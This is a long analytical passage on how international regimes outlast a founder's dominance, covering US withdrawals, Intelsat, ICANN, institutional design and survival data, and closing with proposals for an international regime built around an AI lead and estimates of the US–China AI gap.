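Notice periods prevented withdrawal only when an election came in time. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress required a year's notice and full payment of fees before any exit. Trump gave notice in July 2020, and President Joe Biden cancelled it on taking office the following January. In 2025 Trump gave notice at the start of a four-year term, so the rule only delayed the legal exit by a year. Despite the payment requirement, the administration stopped funding at once and left with about $260 million in fees unpaid.

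Congress has blocked new international commitments more effectively than it has prevented presidents from leaving existing ones. Its inaction left the TPP unratified, much as the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations. The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, but a president was still able to order withdrawal on his own. A 2023 law does forbid a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. But no president has tested the law, and it does not require a president to keep troops in Europe.

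The privileges of membership seem to have been a stronger restraint. The United States has stayed in the United Nations, where it has a veto, and in the World Bank and the IMF, where it has the most votes. It has left bodies where it had less influence and disabled the court whose rulings it could not block. This pattern fits Schweller's doubts better than Ikenberry's argument, because the United States kept the institutions that bound it least.

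Ikenberry's defenders can reply that the court did bind the United States for a time. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. The United States had backed down even though it wanted to break the rules and was strong enough to do so. The threat of retaliation probably mattered more than respect for the court, but the ruling made retaliation lawful and helped the Europeans act together.

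Ikenberry's expectation that other members would keep institutions going has also proved fairly accurate. Japan and its partners completed the trade pact, and most large trading powers now have a way to settle appeals with one another.

Leaving may also damage a state's reputation, as Keohane would expect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research in which states that left economic organisations were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements the following year. This penalty may be weaker for the United States. In 2025 the European Union, Japan and others negotiated new tariff deals with Washington while it was breaking its existing commitments, because they needed access to the American market.

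## What became of regimes built on an early American lead in technology?

The United States has recently blocked or abandoned regimes that it still had the power to lead. In two earlier cases, it shared a technology in which it was well ahead and later gave up most of its formal control. These were Intelsat, the body that ran international communications satellites from 1964, and the domain name system, which lets computers find one another on the internet.

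### Why share a system that America could build alone?

In the early 1960s the United States had the satellites and the money to build a global communications system. Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the country in it. According to COMSAT (1978), the company ordered its first satellite in April 1964, four months before the international agreement, and raised about $196 million from investors in June.

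Other governments had put little pressure on Washington to share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the decision mainly to the Cold War. President John F. Kennedy wanted a quick success in space and influence in developing countries. Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built its own system for the profitable traffic between rich countries. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, so that poorer countries could use them with simpler equipment.

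The United States also needed some foreign consent. A telephone link needs a ground station at each end, and an international body allocated radio frequencies, with one vote for each country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the United States brought in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight.

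### Control now, concessions later

The interim agreement of August 1964, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member ownership and votes in proportion to its investment. Negotiators based the shares on forecasts of telephone traffic. Comsat, which also managed the system, received 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Later members could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. Comsat's share could therefore not fall below about 50.6 per cent (83 per cent of 61).

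Once a quorum was present, Comsat had enough votes to decide routine matters by itself. On 14 listed matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, it needed at least 12.5 votes from other members. If every European member opposed a launch plan, the plan would fail, because Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them. But for several urgent decisions about the first satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5 after 60 days. Comsat could then proceed with the votes of those three countries, so Europe could only delay these decisions.

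In return, the United States accepted a review. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and Washington then had three months to call a conference. All sides expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. Forethought reports that American negotiators saw later concessions as what they would give in exchange for early control, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

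In Ikenberry's bargain the leader makes its concessions first, but here the United States took control first and promised to share it afterwards. This order made sense because the most important choice, the type of satellite, came early and would be expensive to undo.

### The renegotiation of 1969–71

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969, when Intelsat had 68 members. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, recalled in COMSAT History that the organisation had until then been "very much a creature of the United States". The talks lasted 27 months, and a compromise from Japan and Australia became the basis for the final text. Governments began signing it in August 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

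Under the permanent agreement, published in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), a member's investment share was based on its use of the satellites. No member of the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other members. Comsat continued to manage the system under contract for six more years, and then Intelsat's own staff took over.

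Comsat also lost its absolute veto. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, however few votes they had. With 40 per cent of the votes, Comsat could still prevent a two-thirds majority. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule it, so it needed at least three allies to block a decision.

The review date required the United States to negotiate but not to concede. The interim agreement would continue until a new one replaced it, and the new one needed approval from two-thirds of the members, holding at least two-thirds of the shares. Since Comsat held more than half the shares, the United States could have kept the old terms by refusing new ones.

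Outside pressure probably explains why it did not. Members could leave with three months' notice, and the Europeans wanted the right to build a regional system. American officials disagreed about how to respond. A secret memorandum written before the conference, now in the National Archives, records that a Comsat executive had recommended voting for the European proposal, while a government official was reluctant. The United States also had less to lose by sharing control because it had already achieved its main aim. By July 1969, Intelsat's geostationary satellites covered the whole globe.

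The final agreement let members build separate international systems after consulting Intelsat about technical compatibility and "significant economic harm". Intelsat could only make recommendations, so its monopoly no longer had much legal protection.

Intelsat still had some practical protection, because the United States controlled the rockets. The interim terms had required contractors to share inventions from jointly financed work, but excluded anything to do with launchers. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* shows that Comsat complained to the State Department in December 1970 about American launches for other countries' regional satellites. When NASA later launched two Franco-German satellites called Symphonie, it required that they not compete commercially with Intelsat. By protecting Intelsat this way, the United States gave its partners a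 reason to end its lead in rockets, and strengthened the French case for Ariane, a European rocket that first flew in 1979.

### How the American share fell

| Date | Comsat's share of Intelsat | Rule on its votes |
|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61.0% | Equal to its share, with a floor of about 50.6% |
| February 1973 | Set by use | No more than 40% |
| 1996 | 19% | No more than 40% |
| July 2001 | 21.8% | Treaty voting ended with privatisation |

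The 1996 figure comes from GAO, the American government's auditors, and the 2001 figure from GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004). Comsat was still the largest owner in both years.

The fall in America's share exaggerates the decline in its position. The original share included long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico as well as calls abroad. In 1972 American regulators decided to move this domestic traffic to domestic satellites. According to COMSAT, Alaska's traffic began to move in 1973 and Hawaii's in 1976. Because shares now depended on use, the United States reduced its own share by moving this traffic.

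Members had good reasons to stay in Intelsat even after some of them could build satellites. It had more than 100 members by 1977, and its newest satellites could carry 6,000 telephone calls at once, compared with 240 for the first. A country that launched a satellite with nine neighbours could reach those nine, but it still needed Intelsat to reach the other 90. It could also belong to both systems, and Europe, the Arab states and Indonesia all built their own satellites without having to leave Intelsat.

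These systems still took business from Intelsat, and the United States, its founder, helped bring in more competitors. In 1984 the Reagan administration decided that private companies should be allowed to compete with Intelsat. PanAmSat, the first of them to attempt a global system, launched a satellite in 1988. Undersea fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic. Gleason, an American official, told Congress in 1997 that Intelsat and its maritime counterpart saw these rivals as enough of a threat to consider restructuring.

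Competition also weakened the bargain between rich and poor members. Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, so when it cut prices to keep customers on busy routes, it also had to cut them on quiet routes, where it had no competitors. Forethought gives this as one reason why rich countries stopped supporting the arrangement. Another was the end of the Cold War, which made the United States less interested in using satellites to win over developing countries.

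Intelsat's competitors complained that it paid little tax and was immune from lawsuits, and its own managers found that governments took too long to make decisions. Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company. In March 2000 Congress passed a law that made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market depend on how it privatised. The United States could therefore still dictate terms by controlling access to its market, though it could no longer do so through its votes. The European Commission warned that the law might conflict with American trade commitments, but no formal dispute followed.

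On 18 July 2001 Intelsat, which then had 148 member countries, transferred its satellites to a company registered in Bermuda. Its members received shares in proportion to their investment. According to GAO, a small treaty organisation remained to check that the company continued to serve poor countries and those that depended heavily on it.

Intelsat operated for 28 years after the United States gave up its majority of the votes. This is good evidence that a regime can outlast its founder's formal control, but weaker evidence that it can outlast its founder's dominance, because the United States remained the largest owner and the leading space power outside the Soviet bloc. Intelsat ended because of competition, not because nobody could lead it. It had been the only provider of global satellite service of its kind, but by 2001 customers could buy similar services from several companies.

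### The internet's address book

The domain name system translates a name such as example.org into the number that identifies a computer. The root zone file, at the top of the system, lists every ending, such as .org or .fr, and the computers that hold its records. If two versions of this file conflicted, the same name could lead to different computers.

The United States had authority over the root zone file because the internet grew out of a network its Defense Department built. In 1998 it handed daily management to ICANN, a new non-profit organisation in California. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* describes ICANN's approach as "multistakeholder", meaning companies, engineers, user groups and governments all take part in making policy. But ICANN worked under contract to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce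 Department agency that had to approve every change to the file. The NTIA never refused a change that ICANN requested, but other governments objected to its power to do so.

Several governments wanted the United Nations to take over internet governance. At UN summits in 2003 and 2005, countries including China, Brazil and Iran called for joint control by governments, but the summits produced only a discussion forum. India proposed a UN committee for internet policy in 2011. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, began to reveal the extent of American surveillance online. That October, ICANN and the internet's other main technical bodies called for faster "globalization" of the functions that ICANN performed under its American contract. Washington found this pressure harder to dismiss because it came from organisations that had generally preferred the American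 arrangement to a UN one.

In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it would give up its role, but it ruled out any replacement led by governments. ICANN's participants took two years to agree on a plan. Many members of Congress feared that hostile governments would gain influence, and spending laws barred the NTIA from completing the transfer in the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years. The ban ended on 30 September 2016, and the contract expired the next day. On 20 October, the NTIA stopped requiring Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone file, to get NTIA approval for changes.

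The United States gave up its power to approve changes and to move the work from ICANN to another operator. A body representing ICANN's participants gained the power to reject budgets, dismiss the board and start the process of moving the work elsewhere. The board can reject the unanimous advice of the governments' advisory committee with a 60 per cent vote.

But ICANN remained under California law, and the United States kept a seat on its advisory committee. The United States had also kept the naming system out of the UN, where China and Russia would have had more influence. In March 2022 ICANN rejected a request from Ukraine, which had American support in its war with Russia, to remove Russia's top-level domains from the root. The decision suggests that ICANN could act independently in a political crisis, though it did not directly test whether ICANN would resist Washington.

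### Two kinds of lock-in

A government that wanted its own naming system would not have needed much technology. It could have copied the root zone file and ordered its country's networks to use the copy, but its citizens might then have lost touch with the rest of the internet whenever the two versions diverged. Intelsat members also gained from a wide network, but they could join a regional satellite system and still use the global one. A computer normally needs one answer when it looks up a name, so the naming system's network effect was much stronger, and it did not depend on the United States keeping its technological lead.

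The Intelsat treaty required the United States to call a conference of all members by a set date. The ICANN contract also had an expiry date, but only the United States could decide whether to renew it, and it had the option of extending the contract until 2019. Outside pressure therefore mattered more in the ICANN case. Supporters of the handover in Washington also argued that it completed a move to private management that had begun in 1998.

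In both cases, the United States' early choices lasted longer than its control. It got geostationary satellites with global coverage, and a naming system run mainly by private organisations. Later members gained more say, but changing the basic design of these systems would have been expensive or disruptive. A founder that cares more about design than about votes may therefore lose fairly little by giving up votes later.

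### Why these cases were relatively easy

Neither communications satellites nor the internet gave its owner a decisive military advantage. Armed forces used both, but sharing a telephone satellite or the internet's root zone file did not let another state defeat the United States. Even so, the Intelsat agreement exempted separate systems built solely for national security, and the United States shared the commercial satellite service but withheld its rocket technology, which had the clearest military use.

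The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and launched a much smaller rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Most of the countries that bargained over Intelsat's permanent terms were American allies or had friendly relations with Washington. The internet's naming system included China and Russia, but they only had to share a list of addresses, not limit their power.

Both leads also faded slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. Ten years passed between the opening of the Intelsat conference and the end of Comsat's management contract. After 16 years of American oversight, the ICANN handover took two and a half years from announcement to completion. Throughout both transitions, the old arrangements kept working and no competitor was about to make them obsolete.

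## Which design features let a regime absorb shifts in power?

The founders of Intelsat and the United Nations both wrote rules that would apply as members' relative power changed. Intelsat's founders agreed in 1964 to reopen its terms within about five years, and from 1973 its members' votes depended on how much they used the satellites. The United Nations' founders gave five states permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council and set no date for reconsidering them.

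### Why states write flexible rules

*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) sets out the standard theory of design choices. It assumes that governments design institutions deliberately to deal with particular problems. A government signing a long agreement, for example, cannot know how much the agreement will burden it later, so it might refuse to sign and lose the benefits of cooperation. Signing is safer if the rules allow for adjustment, so the theory predicts more flexible agreements where the future is more uncertain.

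A regime can have two kinds of flexibility. Adaptive flexibility lets a member set aside a rule for a while, leaving the rule in place for everyone else. Transformative flexibility lets members change the rules themselves. A rising power usually wants transformative flexibility, because a temporary exemption does not give it more votes.

Flexibility has drawbacks, because renegotiation takes time and lets each member hold out for a larger share. These drawbacks grow with the number of members. Commodity agreements, which try to steady the prices of goods such as coffee, have about forty members. Those members renegotiate much less often than the seven G7 governments do on monetary matters.

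The theory also predicts that governments unsure of their own future will want vetoes, to protect themselves from unpleasant surprises. This works against the first prediction, because the same governments want to be able to change the rules but also to stop others from changing them.

### Rules that redistribute power

Members can keep votes in line with power by using a formula that adjusts them automatically. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The Council updates the population figures every year, so a growing country gains weight without negotiating for it. The IMF's formula only guides negotiations, which is why China has had to bargain for its votes. Founders give up more under an automatic formula, because they agree in advance to lose votes and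 get nothing in return when they do. Members also have to agree on what the formula should measure. The EU's uses population but not how much money each country contributes.

Scheduled reviews commit members to less. For the first thirty years after the Antarctic Treaty came into force in 1961, members could change it only by unanimous consent. Since then, any of the states that run the treaty can call a conference, which can propose changes by majority. Koremenos and colleagues see those thirty years as time for governments to learn how the treaty worked and what burdens it placed on them. No state has called a conference. A review reopens settled questions as well as outdated rules, and several of these states have rival claims to Antarctic territory.

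A high threshold for amendments restrains a founder while it is dominant but protects its privileges after it declines. Suppose that a founder has 40 per cent of the votes in a new regime and its close allies have 25. If an amendment needs two-thirds, the founder and its allies are less than 2 points short of being able to rewrite the rules. If it needs 85 per cent, they must find 20 points among the other members, who can therefore trust the rules more. Thirty years later, the founder's share has fallen to 20 per cent. It can still block an amendment alone under the 85 per cent rule, but not under the two-thirds rule.

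Some treaties limit this problem by making certain changes easier than others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the decision binds all members, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

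A treaty can also have an expiry date. Commodity agreements typically last five to seven years before members have to renegotiate them, which gives a rising producer regular chances to ask for more. But a founder that has lost interest can then end the regime by doing nothing. Compliance may also weaken near the end of a treaty that nobody expects to renew, because a government then has no future cooperation to lose by cheating.

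### Rules for stepping aside or leaving

Escape clauses help a government keep to an agreement that has become painful at home. The WTO's safeguard rules, for example, let a member restrict imports temporarily if a sudden surge seriously injures one of its industries. Using the clause must carry a penalty, or governments would use it whenever it suited them. Suppose protecting steel is worth 5 to a government in an ordinary year and 30 in a slump. If it must give its trading partners compensation worth 15, it will use the clause only in a slump. Governments may still stretch the wording. President Bush presented his 2002 steel tariffs as safeguards, and the Appellate Body ruled against them.

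Notice periods slow withdrawal and leave time for bargaining. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but, after talks with the United States, suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. When it revived the withdrawal in January 2003, it argued that only one day of the notice period remained. A government determined to leave can wait out any notice period, and a long one may discourage cautious states from joining.

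### Staff and money of its own

An organisation with its own income is less vulnerable if a founder stops paying. The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856, kept the lower river open to shipping. It collected dues from ships, borrowed on private markets and maintained its own vessels, police and courts (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018, *Death of international organizations*). It survived the Austro-Prussian War and the First World War. After the First World War, the victors expelled Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey. The commission's membership then reflected the new distribution of power, and it continued its work until 1939.

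Few governments would grant an organisation that much independence today. Staff can pursue their own aims, and a founder may turn against a body it cannot control, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

### Informal influence for the strongest

Written rules describe only part of how an organisation works. The political scientist Randall Stone adds two kinds of power to the formal power of votes and vetoes. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the organisation's head. A state has structural power when it has an attractive alternative outside the organisation and would hurt the other members by taking it.

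A state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly damage its interests. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) argues that members respond by trading control over time. Weaker states get a larger share of formal control in ordinary times than their strength would justify, and in return the leading state can take temporary control when its interests are strongly affected.

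Stone's main example is the IMF, where a weak Executive Board and strong management let the United States intervene. He expects it to intervene when an important country urgently needs a loan and the normal rules stand in the way. Researchers broadly agree that countries politically important to the United States get larger loans or easier conditions, though they disagree about how often this happens.

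The arrangement can fail in two ways. If the leader intervenes too often, other members may decide that the organisation is no longer worth belonging to. If intervening is too difficult, the leader may disengage. Courts make intervention especially difficult because judges have to give legal reasons for their decisions. This may help explain why Washington stayed in the IMF but disabled the WTO's court.

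In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone expects a decline in American structural power to force the United States to show more restraint, so that formal rules matter more. The votes that a founder gave up with little sacrifice at its peak could then become valuable. Informal influence therefore helps keep a strong founder inside a regime, but it may make the regime's later adjustment harder.

### Outside options set the pace

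A rising member also needs some way to make the others adjust. Lipscy (2015) compares international institutions to firms in a market. If rival institutions can form easily, a dissatisfied member can turn to one of them, so the other members have to give it more influence or risk its departure. The institution can refuse if network effects or other barriers keep rivals out. Lipscy said in an APARC interview, *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, that institutions facing competition tend to "adjust flexibly or collapse", while those without it can resist change and remain relevant.

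Lipscy tested whether competition makes institutions adjust faster to shifts in power by comparing the IMF with the World Bank, which have the same founders, nearly the same members and similar voting systems. The World Bank faces more competition, because many institutions lend for development but few can lend on a large scale in a currency crisis. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984 but reached joint second place in the IMF only in 1992, which fits his theory. Competition may not explain the whole delay, because IMF quotas also affect how much members can borrow, which gives members another reason to resist losing share.

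Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* also examines Intelsat and ICANN. Intelsat fits the book's argument well, since Europeans could threaten to build their own system. ICANN looks harder to explain, because Washington gave up formal control of a naming system that had hardly any competition.

States can use withdrawal to bargain. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a working paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, finds that many regional hegemons that leave an organisation later return, often after reforms.

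### The Security Council's fixed privileges

At the UN's founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, many smaller states tried to limit the veto held by the Security Council's five permanent members. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, warned that there would be no Charter without the veto and tore up his copy. The smaller states gave way, according to Koremenos and colleagues, because they thought the Council could not enforce its decisions without the permanent members' armies and money.

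The veto has helped to keep powerful states in the UN. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council has left, whereas Japan, Germany and Italy all left the League of Nations. The League usually required unanimity too, but it did not count the votes of the parties to a dispute, so Japan could not stop the Assembly from condemning its conquest of Manchuria. In the Security Council, Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the day after the invasion began. A permanent member that stays away can lose the chance to use its veto. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council in June 1950 when it called for military help for South Korea, and he returned that August.

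Members have not always obeyed the Council. Stone notes that the United States sidelined the Council when it would not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Members have enlarged the Council only once, after the General Assembly voted in December 1963 to add four elected seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members nevertheless ratified the change by August 1965, probably because refusing would have offended dozens of newly independent states and the new seats left their vetoes intact.

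The UN Security Council had 11 seats for 51 member states in 1945 and now has 15 for 193. India, the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat, and neither does Germany, whose economy is larger than Britain's or France's. The Charter required the General Assembly to consider a review conference in 1955, but members have never held one.

The veto only partly explains why the UN Security Council has resisted reform. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed six new permanent seats, but their plan never came to a vote. African governments wanted new permanent members to have vetoes as well, while countries such as Italy and Pakistan opposed permanent seats for their rivals. The lack of competition probably matters too, since no other body can lawfully authorise force on behalf of the whole UN. The Council can therefore resist reform without becoming irrelevant, as Lipscy's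 theory predicts.

### How many organisations die?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ended, at an average age of 23 years. About 29 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s.

| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
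| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 |
| It lapsed into inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with or joined another body | 40 |
| Its treaty expired | 4 |
| Unknown | 6 |

Nearly half of these organisations therefore passed their work to another body. The proportion seems to be higher among major organisations. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) found that 21 of 26 major organisations left behind legal arrangements, institutions or assets that others took over. For instance, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization took over from the International Institute of Agriculture.

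Other organisations still exist but do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, a study of international economic organisations since 1950, Gray (2018) classified about 38 per cent as "zombies" of this kind, 52 per cent as alive and working, and 10 per cent as dead. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed only in 2012. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented staff and make policy independently.

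### Does design make them last?

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether design affected survival in a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. Of these, 36 had ended outright, 16 had been replaced by successors and 9 had merged into other bodies. They checked each founding treaty for a withdrawal clause, a loosely worded mandate, a procedure for amendment or expiry, and majority voting, and recorded whether the organisation had more than 50 permanent staff.

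Since 1945, organisations with more than 50 staff have had about one-ninth the risk of death of smaller ones, after allowing for factors such as wars between members and the distribution of power. Including at least three of the four flexible features in a treaty had no clear effect on this risk, but the estimate is so imprecise that flexibility could have cut the risk by more than half or tripled it. Majority voting was associated with a higher risk in roughly the first ten years and a lower risk afterwards.

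The result for staff size also needs caution. Exact numbers were missing for a third of the sample, mostly organisations that had failed. If Debre and Dijkstra found descriptions of an organisation but no sign of a large staff, they classed it as small. An obscure body that failed long ago may have left few records of its staff, so this method could exaggerate the advantage of size. They also acknowledge that major powers may invest most in the organisations they already want to keep. Large staffs would then be correlated with survival even if they did nothing to cause it.

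Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. One was Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, which ended when Soviet power collapsed. Its members no longer wanted it, and its staff could not keep it going.

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, an organisation with ten more members has about a 27 per cent lower risk of ending. A large membership may make an organisation more resilient, but successful organisations also attract members. A large membership also makes rules harder to renegotiate, so a feature that helps an organisation survive may not help it adjust.

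Studies that look only at famous survivors cannot separate these explanations. If 80 of 100 long-lived organisations have notice periods, that is evidence that notice periods work only if they were less common among organisations that died. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticises research on NATO for seldom comparing it with alliances that dissolved. Including the failures removes this survivorship bias, but the effect of design is still hard to isolate because states choose both the design and how much to support it. According to research that Stone summarises, governments also include some enforcement clauses that they never mean to use, so treaty texts can mislead.

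### Binding the founder or adjusting to its decline

The table sets each feature against three events a regime might face. The entries are judgements based on the cases and theories above, because the statistics do not test most of these features separately.

| Feature | A rival catches up | The founder withdraws | A member cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by formula | Helps: votes move without a new bargain | Helps a little: remaining members' shares adjust | Little effect |
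| Scheduled reviews | Help if members have reason to agree | Help a little: a chance to bargain first | Help a little: a chance to tighten rules |
| High majorities or vetoes for amendment | Hinder: those with privileges can refuse | Hinder if the founder stays and obstructs | Mixed: protect the rule but also its loopholes |
| Escape clauses | Little effect on votes, but ease pressure at home | Help: give the founder a lesser step than leaving | Mixed: limit some breaches and excuse others |
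| Limited duration | Helps: terms reopen regularly | Hinders: the founder can let the regime lapse | Hinders near the end |
| Notice periods | Little effect | Help: buy time | Little effect |
| Independent staff and funds | Help the work continue, but do not move votes | Help most if the income is independent | Help: staff can report breaches |
| Informal influence for the strongest | Hinders if the rival has none | Helps: gives the founder a reason to stay | Hinders if the cheat is the founder |

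Rules that are hard to change make a founder's early promise more believable, but they also make it harder to give a rising member influence that matches its power. Short terms and easy amendment reduce this problem but let a founder escape its promise while it is still strong. The Montreal Protocol suggests a partial answer, which is to make the regime's basic commitments hard to change and let a majority make specified adjustments. A regime could treat votes the same way, using a formula to reallocate them automatically and setting a high threshold for changing the formula. The founder would have to accept this at the start, when it has the most power to refuse and may not yet believe that it will decline.

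## Could a regime built around an AI lead survive the loss of that lead?

No state has built an international regime around a lead in AI, but several writers have proposed one. Their proposals differ in how tightly they would bind the leader and in what a follower would still gain once it had models as good as the leader's.

### Four proposals

In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that enormous AI capabilities give their owner dominance only if nobody else can match them. Whoever had them first could use the lead for "unopposed preparation". They would set AI systems to invent attacks and defences, deploy the best defences with a wide margin of safety, and watch for physical threats. Anyone who later built an equally powerful system would find those defences already in place.

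Drexler later applied this idea to rival states. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he proposed that great powers shift their arms industries to defensive weapons and check one another's forces by methods that reveal some facts while keeping others secret. He assigns each side a value of 95 for mutual security, 100 for winning a race for dominance, and −100 for losing it. A state with a probability *p* of winning can expect 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from racing, which exceeds 95 only if *p* is above 97.5 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and Drexler admits that they may understate how much a state would value crushing an adversary.

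Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain at least a temporary lead in AI, partly by keeping chips from its rivals. The coalition would use this lead to become militarily superior and share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, its adversaries would do better to accept the same terms than to keep competing. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of this strategy, notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call it the "entente".

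The philosopher William MacAskill set out the most detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found a joint project to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that kept the rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

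Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could take most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies would have no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the other 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. It could then meet the first condition alone and would need other founders' support only for the second.

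Members would promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project without its approval. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut them down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. MacAskill wants to make as few permanent decisions as possible, so these terms would last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first.

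An alternative plan, open global investment, would leave AI development to companies, probably American ones. People and governments everywhere, including governments that the United States regards as rivals, could buy shares in them. The United States would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. The plan could start sooner than a treaty organisation because it relies on existing property law.

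| Plan | What the leader gives up | What a follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | The pursuit of superiority in attack, and some secrecy | Protection from attack, and ways to check the leader's forces |
| Amodei | Exclusive use of AI's benefits | A share of those benefits in return for political support |
| MacAskill | Sole control of major decisions, and frontier training outside the project | Votes, profits and chips for members; limited access and promises of non-interference for others that comply |
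| Open global investment | The power to seize the companies or exclude foreign owners | Profits and shareholders' votes |

Amodei's coalition binds its leader least, since it asks followers to stop competing while the leader mainly promises to share. Much of what followers would gain from his plan and MacAskill's is access to the leader's models, which they would no longer need once they had equally good models of their own. Drexler's defences should keep more of their value. Shares in American companies would probably fall if Chinese models took their customers, but they would still be worth something.

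### How large is the lead, and is it growing?

Since 2023 every model at the frontier has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index.

For much of 2026 the AI gap between the US and China seemed to be closing. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent.

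By early December the American lead looked much larger. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), by the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), reports that the best American model scored 65 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder in late October, and Kimi dropped from fourth in the world under the old version to twelfth under the new one. The new tests include more real software engineering and scientific research, so they may have exposed a gap that was already there.

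Estimates of the lead in months also grew. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts China's lag at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, says the lead had been three to six months. He attributes the change to American efforts to block chip smuggling, Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

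A lead can stay the same length in months while the gap in ability grows. In early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the leaders must have been improving faster than that.

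China's shortage of computing power suggests that the American lead in AI will last or widen. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expects it to stay far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, its American competitor, and considers it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

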